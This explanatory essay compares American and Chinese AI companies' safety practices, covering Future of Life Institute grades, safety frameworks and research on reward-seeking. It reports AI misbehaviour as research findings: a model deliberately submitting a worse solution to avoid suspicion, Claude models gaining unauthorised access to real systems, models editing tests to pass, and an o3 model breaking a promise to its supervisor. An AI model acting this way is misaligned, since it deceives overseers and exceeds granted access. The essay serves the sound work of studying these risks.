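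Behavioural tests give direct evidence about models' current alignment, and researchers can run the same tests on models from different countries. But the tests become less reliable as models become more capable. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic compares the problem to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than it otherwise would. And if a developer trains a model until every visible fault disappears, the model will look good whether or not the underlying cause has gone.

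Bad test results are more informative than good ones. If a model deceives its testers, its developer has failed at a comparatively easy version of the problem. A model that passes might be well aligned or might have faults that the tests cannot detect. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios could look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

Published policy alone is the weakest of these kinds of evidence, because a company can easily make a promise and later change it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, and it calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Policies still have some value, because employees and journalists can hold the company to them. A company with no published plan for controlling superintelligence may also have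 no private one.

### When silence looks like carelessness

Companies in different countries face different pressures to publish safety frameworks, so a missing framework can mean different things. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the companies in each country are careful. In the United States, where customers and regulators expect a published framework, 95% of careful companies and 60% of careless ones publish one. In China, where companies mostly report to officials in private, 30% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones do. Among companies that publish no framework, about 11% would then be careful in the United States, compared with about 47% in China.

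If five of 100 careful American companies and 40 of 100 careless ones had no published framework, an American company without one would have only an 11% chance of being careful. If the figures for Chinese companies were 70 and 80, a Chinese company without a framework would still have a 47% chance of being careful. Applying the American standard to both would overstate the danger from the Chinese company, because even careful Chinese companies would usually publish no framework.

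The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this difficulty in its own grading. It relies mainly on public information, cannot verify what companies report, and finds it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It can see almost nothing of some important precautions, including how much a company spends to protect its models' weights from theft. Five of the nine companies it graded answered its questionnaire, including Z.ai, one of the three Chinese companies. The other two Chinese companies did not answer, and neither did xAI or Mistral. The institute gave its graders a summary of China's laws, technical standards and policy guidance to help them interpret the Chinese evidence.

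Secrecy can also make a company look safer than it is. Journalists and former employees expose many failures at American companies, while similar failures in China may never become public. A count of known accidents could therefore favour China, just as a count of published policies favours the United States, because both counts depend on how much becomes public. When a company discloses little, it is usually fair to be less certain about its risk, which could be higher or lower than it appears. This uncertainty is itself a problem because outsiders cannot correct mistakes they never hear about.

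### Loyalty to one's own country

Many people comparing the two countries live in one of them. A participant in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* suspects that some American safety advocates are partly moved by a feeling, perhaps unconscious, that it would be better for their own nation to end the world than for China to do it. This is speculation about their motives, but loyalty could easily affect how people interpret ambiguous evidence. For instance, an American might see a government's power to halt a company's work as sensible oversight at home and as authoritarian control in China, although it could prevent the same accident in both places.

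*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* contains several arguments that have little to do with whether engineers can control an AI. One participant praises Americans for giving to charity and creating Wikipedia. Another assumes that Xi Jinping's administration is less corrupt than the American government and cares more about its people.

A third participant asks more useful questions, such as whether Chinese companies have published plans for aligning superintelligence and whether any of their workers have resigned over safety. Another replies that these questions move the comparison away from general differences of culture and politics, and points to Concordia AI's 2024 report on AI safety in China. The report describes a Chinese debate that sometimes extends to human extinction, though it is less prominent than the American one. China had seemed silent on the subject partly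 because English-speaking readers had not yet read what was written there. The question about resignations favours the United States, because a Chinese engineer who resigned in protest might not be able to say so in public.

One safeguard is to decide what would count as good evidence before looking at either country, and then imagine the same facts with the countries' names swapped. Someone who calls an American company's broken promise an understandable response to competition should say the same of a Chinese company's, unless there is specific evidence against it. Judges from several countries can also help, particularly if they grade separately. The Future of Life Institute's panel has seven members, one working in Beijing and the rest in North America or Britain. The institute accepts that their backgrounds affect their judgements, but it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders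 cannot check whether the member in Beijing graded the Chinese companies differently than the other members did.

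## The argument that the builder's country makes no difference

Comparing countries would be pointless if everyone who built a superintelligence would fail in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument most bluntly in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are answering people who want the "good guys" to build superintelligence first. They write that the AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest," so it does not matter who wins the race or how careful the winners say they are.

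The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence.
2. Developers everywhere train their models in the same way, with large-scale pretraining followed by reinforcement learning.
3. Some developers are more careful than others, but the differences are small beside what success would take.

If all three are true, no country's developers are more likely than another's to build a superintelligence that humanity survives.

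The idea predates the current rivalry with China. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander considered what to do if a villain got to use the first superintelligence. He said he would declare victory, because any human control over such a system would be more than we have a right to expect.

Some Chinese commentators make a milder claim. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article for the state-run Global Times, reports experts' warnings that no winner can escape the risks of AI. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the newspaper that the American effort to contain China was in danger of pushing safety and long-term risks aside. The newspaper has an interest in this message, since an American slowdown would help Chinese companies catch up. Even if the warnings are right, one country's AI could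 still be more dangerous than the other's, so they don't show that the builder's country makes no difference.

### How far alignment methods have come

Almost everyone who works on alignment accepts that nobody yet has a reliable method for aligning a superintelligence. The no-difference argument depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger view that present methods have almost no chance of working, because a method that might work could work better for some builders than for others.

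Current alignment methods work reasonably well on current models. Anthropic's Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection and what a median human would, he would probably choose Claude, though it would be close.

Researchers have also found that good behaviour can spread from one kind of task to another. In 2026 OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and the models improved on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on a small open-weight OpenAI model in *Beneficial Trait RL*. The trained model was also better at resisting prompts designed to push it into a harmful persona.

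The failures are still serious. Chen notes that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites another case, from Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. A model obtained a task's correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

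The main disagreement is over whether good behaviour would carry over to a superintelligence, which might be able to disobey and get away with it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers normally solve such problems by trial and error, but can't do so here because the first serious error would kill everyone.

Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. He sketches a four-step approach that starts by making an AI follow instructions when it has no real chance of going rogue, with the aim that it will behave just as well when it does have that chance. This is a research plan, not a tested method, but developers could carry it out well or badly.

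In *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, leaves open whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. It has made tests of current models its second priority because those tests cannot show what the next generation will do. The evidence therefore supports the first premise as written, but not the near-certainty of failure that Yudkowsky and Soares add to it.

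### Shared methods and shared faults

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks such as writing a program, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. American and Chinese companies use both methods. DeepSeek helped spread this kind of reinforcement learning in January 2025 by publishing how it had trained its R1 model.

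This kind of training has the same weakness no matter who uses it. A grader scores what the model does, whatever the reasons behind it. A model can score well by doing what its developers intended or by predicting what the grader will reward, and both produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. Researchers call the second approach reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model could behave well throughout training and testing, then stop when nobody is grading it.

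Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

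Both copies then took a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a programming task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

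The late version followed the grader and kept the promise less often when OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. A model that cared about its developers' wishes would have kept it more often. The researchers saw a similar trend in harmless choices of programming style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. The grader's preferences influenced the model's style more as training went on, while conflicts between users and OpenAI's leaders changed it by about as much as before. The training had apparently made the model more responsive to its grader in particular, not to authority in general.

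One plausible reason to expect this elsewhere is that a trick that works on one kind of task earns reward only on that task, whereas working out what the grader will reward can earn reward on almost all of them. In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking takes over if training is varied enough, though the rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. Companies in every country want their models to handle varied tasks, so all of them would face this pressure.

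The best test of whether models built in different countries develop the same fault used one American and one Chinese model. Redwood Research trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks that rewarded any solution the automatic tests accepted, and both learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues then measured how much the grader's supposed preference in programming style changed each model's code. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the American model and from 2 to 15 in the Chinese one.

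Both models moved in the same direction, as the second premise predicts, but by very different amounts. The difference does not show that Chinese models are less prone to reward-seeking, because the invented documents described OpenAI's grader and leaders, which may have little relevance to a model from Moonshot. However, Redwood had already noticed that the American model learned to cheat faster.

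In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Højmark and colleagues warn that their method needs so much tuning that a negative result may only mean a poor set-up. Their own evidence that the effect grows during training comes from a single run of a single model. But if the negative result is right, two American models trained by broadly similar methods differ in whether they show the effect.

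The research group Geodesic suggests one explanation in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already shows at least occasionally, so a habit that is common beforehand starts with an advantage. Developers influence those habits by choosing the text and examples a model learns from first. They also decide how hard their graders are to fool and what safety training to add afterwards. The o3 versions in the experiment had not reached that safety training stage.

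Shared methods therefore make American and Chinese models likely to have the same kinds of fault, but not necessarily equally bad ones. Samyani and Jozdien got much weaker results when they tried OpenAI's beneficial training on other models, and they suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models. OpenAI has not published its own data, so another company that knows the general method might still get worse results.

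### What distillation carries over

A company that trains its model on Claude's answers is copying a model that Anthropic has already tried to align. This kind of training, called distillation, may make the countries' models more alike, but how much of Anthropic's alignment work carries over depends on which answers the company collects.

Suppose a company sends a rival's model a million programming problems and trains its own model to imitate the solutions. Its model will get better at programming, but the training data will contain few refusals. Few of the problems are dangerous, and a company that wants a more capable model has little reason to keep any refusals it receives. Some safeguards also run separately from the model, so copying Claude's answers, for example, does not copy Anthropic's filter for questions about biological weapons.

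Distillation should therefore transfer abilities better than safeguards, and the little evidence available is consistent with this. US agencies accuse several companies, including Moonshot, of large-scale distillation. Anthropic, which makes the same complaint about Chinese developers, cites an independent assessment from April 2026 that found Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far less often than leading American models. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K2.5's training data came from American models, so its low refusal rate might have other causes.

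Refusals mainly prevent misuse. For the risk of takeover, it matters more whether a model's underlying tendencies pass to its copy. They sometimes do, even through seemingly unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning. For instance, a teacher model can pass on a preference for owls through lists of numbers. But in the first experiments on the effect, in 2025, it did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models. So if a Chinese company pretrains its own model, that model probably won't pick up Claude's hidden tendencies in this way, whether good or bad.

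Subliminal learning is also imprecise when it does work. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used teacher models that favoured particular shades of red. Students of the teacher that favoured vermilion moved towards several reds at first, but by the end of training their preference for red and scarlet had grown more than their preference for vermilion. If something similar happened with honesty or obedience, a copy might end up with a related trait that differed in important ways.

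Ordinary imitation can still pass on habits that show in the answers, such as a polite tone or a tendency to admit uncertainty. It could also pass on bad habits, for example if the copied solutions include programs that pass their tests without solving the problem. On balance, though, distillation weakens the argument that the builder's country makes no difference. A company can use it to gain dangerous abilities without the original developer's safety work, so its models may be less safe than the originals unless it does that work itself.

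### When differences in care stop mattering

The third premise is that even the most careful developer falls far short. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor. The operators had a well-understood machine and detailed safety manuals that they neglected. AI developers have no comparable understanding of what happens inside their models, so nobody could write them such a manual.

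If they are right, alignment belongs among the hopeless cases, where care makes no difference. To see how sure of that one would have to be, imagine measuring effort and difficulty on the same scale. A careless developer puts in 10 units of effort, a careful one puts in 100, and alignment requires some unknown amount D. Care decides the outcome only in the middling cases, where D is more than 10 but no more than 100:

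P(care decides) = P(10 < D ≤ 100)

The table gives the result for three views about D. "Evenly spread" means that each tenfold range, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100, is equally likely.

| View of the difficulty | Careless developer succeeds | Careful developer succeeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly above 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 90% likely to be above 1,000, otherwise evenly spread from 1 to 1,000 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 3.3 points |
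| Evenly spread from 1 to 10,000 | 25% | 50% | 25 points |

In the table, the difference disappears only for someone who is sure that no one can solve alignment. A person who has no idea how hard alignment is should expect care to matter a good deal. If the careful developer put in only twice as much effort as the careless one (20 units against 10), the difference in the last row would fall but still be about 7.5 points.

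The first premise is therefore in some tension with the third. "Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence" sounds like it means that nobody knows how hard the problem is, which suggests something like the last row. The first row applies only if we know that the problem is extremely hard.

Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject the single scale. In their view, developers don't understand their own machines, so more testing would not help, just as more care would not have helped alchemists make gold. They might be right. But understanding can improve, and some developers do more than others to look inside their models and learn how training shapes them. The objection rules out a difference between countries only if none of that research can succeed before someone builds a superintelligence.

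### "No safer" and "not safe enough"

In the middle row of the table, the careful developer is twice as likely to succeed as the careless one but still fails more than 93% of the time. Its AI would be safer than its rival's but nowhere near safe enough to build. If Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons are sound, no developer's AI would be safe enough, but one developer's could still be safer than another's unless the chance of success is practically zero for both.

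Yudkowsky and Soares's main aim is to persuade governments to stop the race everywhere, and they don't need to show that the builder's country makes no difference to do that. A 93% risk of catastrophe is reason enough to stop, even if a different builder would raise it to 97%. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argues more modestly in Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* that AI endangers those who win the race as well as those who lose it. That can also be true if one winner would be safer than another.

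The stronger claim matters if it is impossible to stop everyone from building superintelligence. A government certain that somebody would build it soon might reasonably prefer a 6.7% chance of survival to a 3.3% chance. But it would first need evidence that its own developers were the careful ones and that racing would not make them careless. It should also be very sure that stopping everyone was impossible, because even a modest chance of a working agreement could raise the chance of survival by more than that difference.

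People who want an American lead can make the opposite mistake. Evidence that American developers are more careful would support the claim that their AI is safer than AI built elsewhere, but it would not show that their AI is safe enough to build quickly.

### Starting from ignorance

A simpler argument, which needs none of the three premises, is that nobody has shown that one country's AI is more likely to escape control than another's, so we should assume the risk is equal. *About the US vs. China argument*, written by someone who lives in neither country, allows that a Chinese system might turn out worse but says "that should be argued".

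This argument is fair as a demand for reasons. Someone who wants to speed up a dangerous technology because a rival's version would be worse ought to give evidence that it would be. The same applies to someone who would rather see China lead because its government might be quicker to stop a dangerous system.

Equal odds are also a fair starting point when we know nothing that separates the countries, but the actual risks may still differ. A person might think it equally likely that American AI is 10 percentage points safer and that Chinese AI is 10 points safer. That person has no reason to favour either country yet, but has good reason to find out which one's AI is safer.

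A lack of evidence counts against a difference only if people have looked in a way that would probably have found one. *China won't win the AI race* reports finding no paper suggesting that Chinese models are unusually good at deception, and takes this as a sign that training them to censor has not made them more deceptive so far. Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that Chinese models are more deceptive. If existing studies had an 80% chance of detecting such a difference and found nothing, that belief should fall to about 17%. If they had only a 10% chance, it should fall only to about 47%.

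Relevant evidence should also replace the assumption of equal odds, even if that evidence is incomplete. How companies test and release their models is one example.

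## What companies in each country do about safety

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year in its AI Safety Index. The July 2026 edition covers five American companies, three Chinese ones and France's Mistral. The American companies score much higher on average, but xAI scores below two of the Chinese companies.

### How the companies scored

The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators range from narrow ones, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models, to broad ones, such as whether it has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The indicator about control plans is in the existential safety domain.

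Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best. They used a fixed standard instead of ranking the companies against each other, and they decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers (F is 0 and A+ is 4.3), averaged them within each domain, and averaged the six domains to get each company's overall score.

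| Company | Country | Overall score | Existential safety | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States (owner) | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | Yes |
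| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | No |

The institute's letter grades conflict in places. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as both a C and a C+, and the written summary allows for a C- in existential safety although no company in the table has more than a D+. The overall numbers do not have this problem, so they are the better basis for comparing countries:

American mean = (2.66 + 2.28 + 2.01 + 1.32 + 0.65) / 5 ≈ 1.78

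Chinese mean = (0.88 + 0.87 + 0.47) / 3 = 0.74

The gap between the countries is about 1.04 points, roughly the difference between a C and a D. Among the American companies, Anthropic scores 2.01 points higher than xAI, nearly twice that gap.

In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China*, host Nathan Labenz argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are responsible for much of America's reputation for better safeguards. Without them, he thinks, American companies would have only a slim edge. The episode carried advertising for Anthropic. The index supports a weaker version of his claim. Removing the two companies lowers the American mean to 1.33 and the gap to 0.59, so they account for a little under half of the original gap. Removing Google DeepMind as well would cut the gap to about 0.25.

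However, Anthropic and OpenAI also make some of the strongest models, so they should carry more weight in a score based on who might build the first superintelligence. As a hypothetical example, suppose each had a 40% chance of being the first American company to build one, and Google DeepMind had the other 20%. The weighted American score would then be about 2.4. If xAI were certain to be first, the American score would be 0.65, which is worse than Z.ai's or Alibaba's.

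The same calculation cannot be done well for China, because the index leaves out Moonshot, whose Kimi models are among the country's strongest. The scores are also not probabilities, so Anthropic's AI is not necessarily three times less likely to kill everyone than Z.ai's, even though its score is three times as high.

Only Meta's grade has improved since the previous edition, in December 2025. xAI and DeepSeek have dropped from a D to an F, and OpenAI and Z.ai have each dropped by one step.

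### Where the gap comes from

The institute publishes a letter grade for each company in each domain. Converting these grades to numbers and averaging them gives a rough score for each country. These scores are slightly too low, because an F counts as zero even if one or two experts gave a better grade.

| Domain | American average | Chinese average |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 |
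| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The countries score almost the same on current harms, the one domain graded mainly on results rather than processes and promises. It covers privacy, serious incidents, military use and scores on safety benchmarks. Alibaba did better than the experts expected. xAI failed, partly because users had reportedly made its Grok model produce sexual images of children on a large scale, and Meta lost marks for its record on children's safety. These harms are serious, but they are weak evidence of whether a company could keep control of a superintelligence.

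The gap between American and Chinese companies is widest in risk assessment, which is also more relevant to a takeover. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test versions of their models that will not refuse requests, because a refusal could hide a dangerous ability. They also bring in outside testers. The experts thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests of whether its models scheme and whether they can do AI research without human help. xAI had published no data on whether its models can do such research. The experts found almost nothing to grade from the Chinese companies.

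Even the leading companies' safety testing had large gaps. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm. OpenAI finished its outside testing only after its staff had used the model widely for some time. During that period, a model with dangerous goals could do damage before any outsider had examined it, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's systems.

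Every company does badly on existential safety, the domain most relevant to human survival. According to the Future of Life Institute, even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no explicit strategy for controlling much more capable AI. They got better grades than the rest mostly because they publish relevant research and support outside researchers. One expert called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Several experts thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build AI that improves itself, which could lead to an irreversible loss of control. Meta, xAI and all three Chinese companies failed in this domain.

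### How far to trust the grades

The institute relies on public documents, which tends to lower the grades of companies that disclose little. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not answer its survey, which can lower a company's grade further because the experts have less evidence and because replying is one of the 37 indicators.

A few other indicators probably favour Western companies. For instance, the experts consider whether a company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and whether it has reported on its practices to the G7, which does not include China. A Chinese company has less reason to do either. But both indicators belong to the information-sharing domain, so they cannot explain the large gap in risk assessment.

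The institute told the experts, in its summary of Chinese rules, that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because their government expects something else of them. Each expert decided how much credit to give for this.

The experts do seem to have made some allowance for regulation, which probably raised the Chinese companies' scores. They attributed the ratings of all three companies largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to the companies' own initiative. The allowance could not have raised the risk assessment scores much, because the experts learned from the summary they read that no binding national rule explicitly dealt with the most extreme risks.

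The index is good evidence that the three leading American companies test for more dangers, and publish more about them, than the Chinese companies it covers. It is weaker evidence of how large the difference is, because outsiders don't know how much unpublished safety work the Chinese companies do.

### What safety frameworks commit companies to

Most safety frameworks require a company to have specific safeguards in place if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability. A company that cannot provide the safeguards should stop developing or releasing the model until it can.

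All five American companies in the index have published a framework, and none of the Chinese companies has. California has required large developers to publish one since January 2026, so doing so is no longer purely a sign of good will. Having a framework also doesn't show that a company is careful. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that xAI had set numerical thresholds for danger without specifying what it would do if a model crossed them, and the experts made the same complaint in July 2026. Alibaba has no framework, but it has safety staff both in the team that builds its Qwen models and in the wider company.

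Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, measured how much 12 companies' safety frameworks commit them to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), they scored each framework against 65 criteria, many of them borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so even Anthropic could have gained 20 percentage points by imitating its competitors.

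The frameworks were especially weak on loss of control, where companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than committing to particular safeguards. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without giving any way to measure severity. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior officer responsible for risk. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies promised, and a company may do more or less than that.

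### The weakened promises to pause

The strongest promise in some early safety frameworks was to stop, alone if necessary, when a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all retreated from it. Anthropic had committed to pausing even if no one else did, but version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy commits it only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute judges that Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled its earlier commitment and that Meta has also backslid.

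Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system of safety pledges has started to weaken before governments have built a durable replacement.

The companies have a serious argument for the change, since a careful developer that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead.

But a company can easily escape a conditional promise. If every company may lower its standards when a rival does, the least careful one can end up setting the standard for all of them. A company might also misjudge how careless its rivals are, whether by mistake or because it benefits from doing so. One expert on the institute's panel thought Anthropic's retreat had weakened safety frameworks across the whole industry. Stelling and colleagues had warned of a similar problem with companies that measured their own risk against their competitors'.

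The promise to stop even if competitors did not was one of the clearest differences between the leading American companies and everyone else, so its weakening matters for the comparison with China. The Chinese companies in the index had published no frameworks and made no such promise. American companies still test and publish more, but it is now harder to predict what they would do after a frightening test result. Their decision may also depend on China, since an American company could cite a Chinese competitor close behind it as a reason not to stop.

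The proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI for a coordinated pause do not specify what would trigger one, what would end it, or who would decide.

### Outside evaluators

Outsiders can check some of a company's claims if they have enough access and independence. The index's experts thought almost no company allowed a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers, and Anthropic had no independent audit.

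American companies have since given outsiders more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, now had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions in what they publish but cannot block publication. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask for delays.

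Evaluators inside a company can examine a model that staff are already using but customers are not, which could close one of the gaps the index exposed. They may also hear about problems the company would rather not publish. Their access still depends on the company's consent, and neither arrangement lets them stop a training run.

A research institute with ties to the government, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), does much of the publicly known outside testing in China. In 2025 it tested 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated two of them as high risk, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). One worry was how often people without expertise could get a model to write a complete cyberattack.

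CAICT did not name the companies behind most of its results, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains. Officials may therefore know which models are dangerous while customers and journalists do not. That might be enough if officials act on the results, but it puts no public pressure on the companies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that CAICT has since added frontier risks to its safety benchmark.

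China also has a body that deals with foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. A June 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment found that it mainly represented the country abroad and, unlike the British and American institutes, did not seem set up to test models.

### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess their models before release, keep testing them afterwards, have people deliberately attack them to find weaknesses, and be open about what they can and cannot do.

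The wording closely resembled the commitments that companies from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul (Carnegie Endowment, January 2025).

An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to look harder at how people might misuse AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Five more companies signed.

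Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, reviewed ten major Chinese companies for a July 2026 report. According to Cognitive Revolution, it found that five of them had recently published a safety evaluation alongside a new model, though not with every release. People also cite an older figure of three laboratories in 13. Its origin is unclear and it covers a different number of laboratories, so the rise from 23% to 50% does not show that publication has doubled.

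Some companies test their models for dangerous abilities without publishing the results. DeepSeek has reportedly checked whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, according to Zhang and colleagues, but it has not released its findings. A misaligned AI would need those abilities to escape its makers' control, so DeepSeek apparently takes that risk seriously enough to test for it. Outsiders cannot tell how good the tests were or what DeepSeek would have done if a model had failed them.

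Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to develop frameworks for managing severe risks, but it still had not published a framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it two years later. The institute credited Z.ai with being more open than other Chinese companies, having some ability to respond to incidents, and taking precautions with the models its own staff use.

Labenz, who spent two weeks in China in July 2026 talking to researchers and company leaders, offers an explanation. People there seem to regard setting standards as the government's job, and a company that published its own might appear to be overstepping. The experts behind the index were more critical. One described leaving everything to the government as "complete passivity", at least for a company building highly advanced AI. Zhang and colleagues found that China's rules mainly target harmful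 content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. The criticism therefore has some merit, since a company that only follows the rules may never prepare for losing control of its models.

Labenz also got the impression that large, established companies such as Alibaba and Tencent do more about safety than the start-ups, which are desperate to catch up with the Americans. The index only partly supports this, because Alibaba scores higher than DeepSeek but almost the same as Z.ai. If the pattern is real, it is worrying, because start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai build several of China's strongest models.

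### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

China has a detailed safety framework written by a nonprofit research laboratory, not a company. Shanghai AI Laboratory published it with Concordia AI in July 2025 as a model for companies to adopt.

The framework sets two thresholds for each major danger, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. If it crosses a "red line", the developer may have to restrict further development or keep the model from the public. A model crosses one of the red lines for biology if it makes harmful organisms easier to obtain and spread. Developers are supposed to estimate a model's abilities before they train it, using trends in how performance rises with size and computing power. They are also supposed to test the model before and after release.

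This framework is very similar in structure to the American ones, and it explicitly covers loss of control. The laboratory's researchers have also applied similar ideas in an assessment, about 100 pages long, of the risks from some 20 Chinese and Western models. Their findings were much like those of Western laboratories, according to the newsletter Import AI. The framework does not bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, but it shows that Chinese experts know how to write such rules, which makes ignorance a less plausible explanation for the companies' silence.

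The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a new national working group on AI safety standards. In a 2024 speech, he argued that safety and capability should rise together, along a 45-degree line on a graph. Labenz found this idea widely accepted in China, along with the view that safety there currently lags behind capability.

The principle is sensible for risks that grow gradually. It could fail if a system became dangerous faster than its developers could respond, because they would be preparing only for abilities they had already seen. Labenz thinks it implies there is little point in building safeguards for abilities that do not exist yet. The laboratory's own framework is more cautious, since it calls for developers to forecast abilities.

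Staff at some Chinese companies have helped to draft similar precautions. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and the start-up MiniMax. For dangers that might be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing before release, thresholds set in advance, and a way for people to shut the system down. It also urges caution in any work that could lead to superintelligence until developers can show it is safe. The contributors do not speak for their employers, and the report does not bind any company.

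### Safety research in China

In early 2023, Chinese researchers published a couple of papers a month on the safety of frontier AI. They published nearly 15 a month by May 2024, according to Concordia AI, and 50 to 60 by the middle of 2026. Labenz's rough guess is that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month. These counts don't measure the papers' quality, but China is clearly active in the field now.

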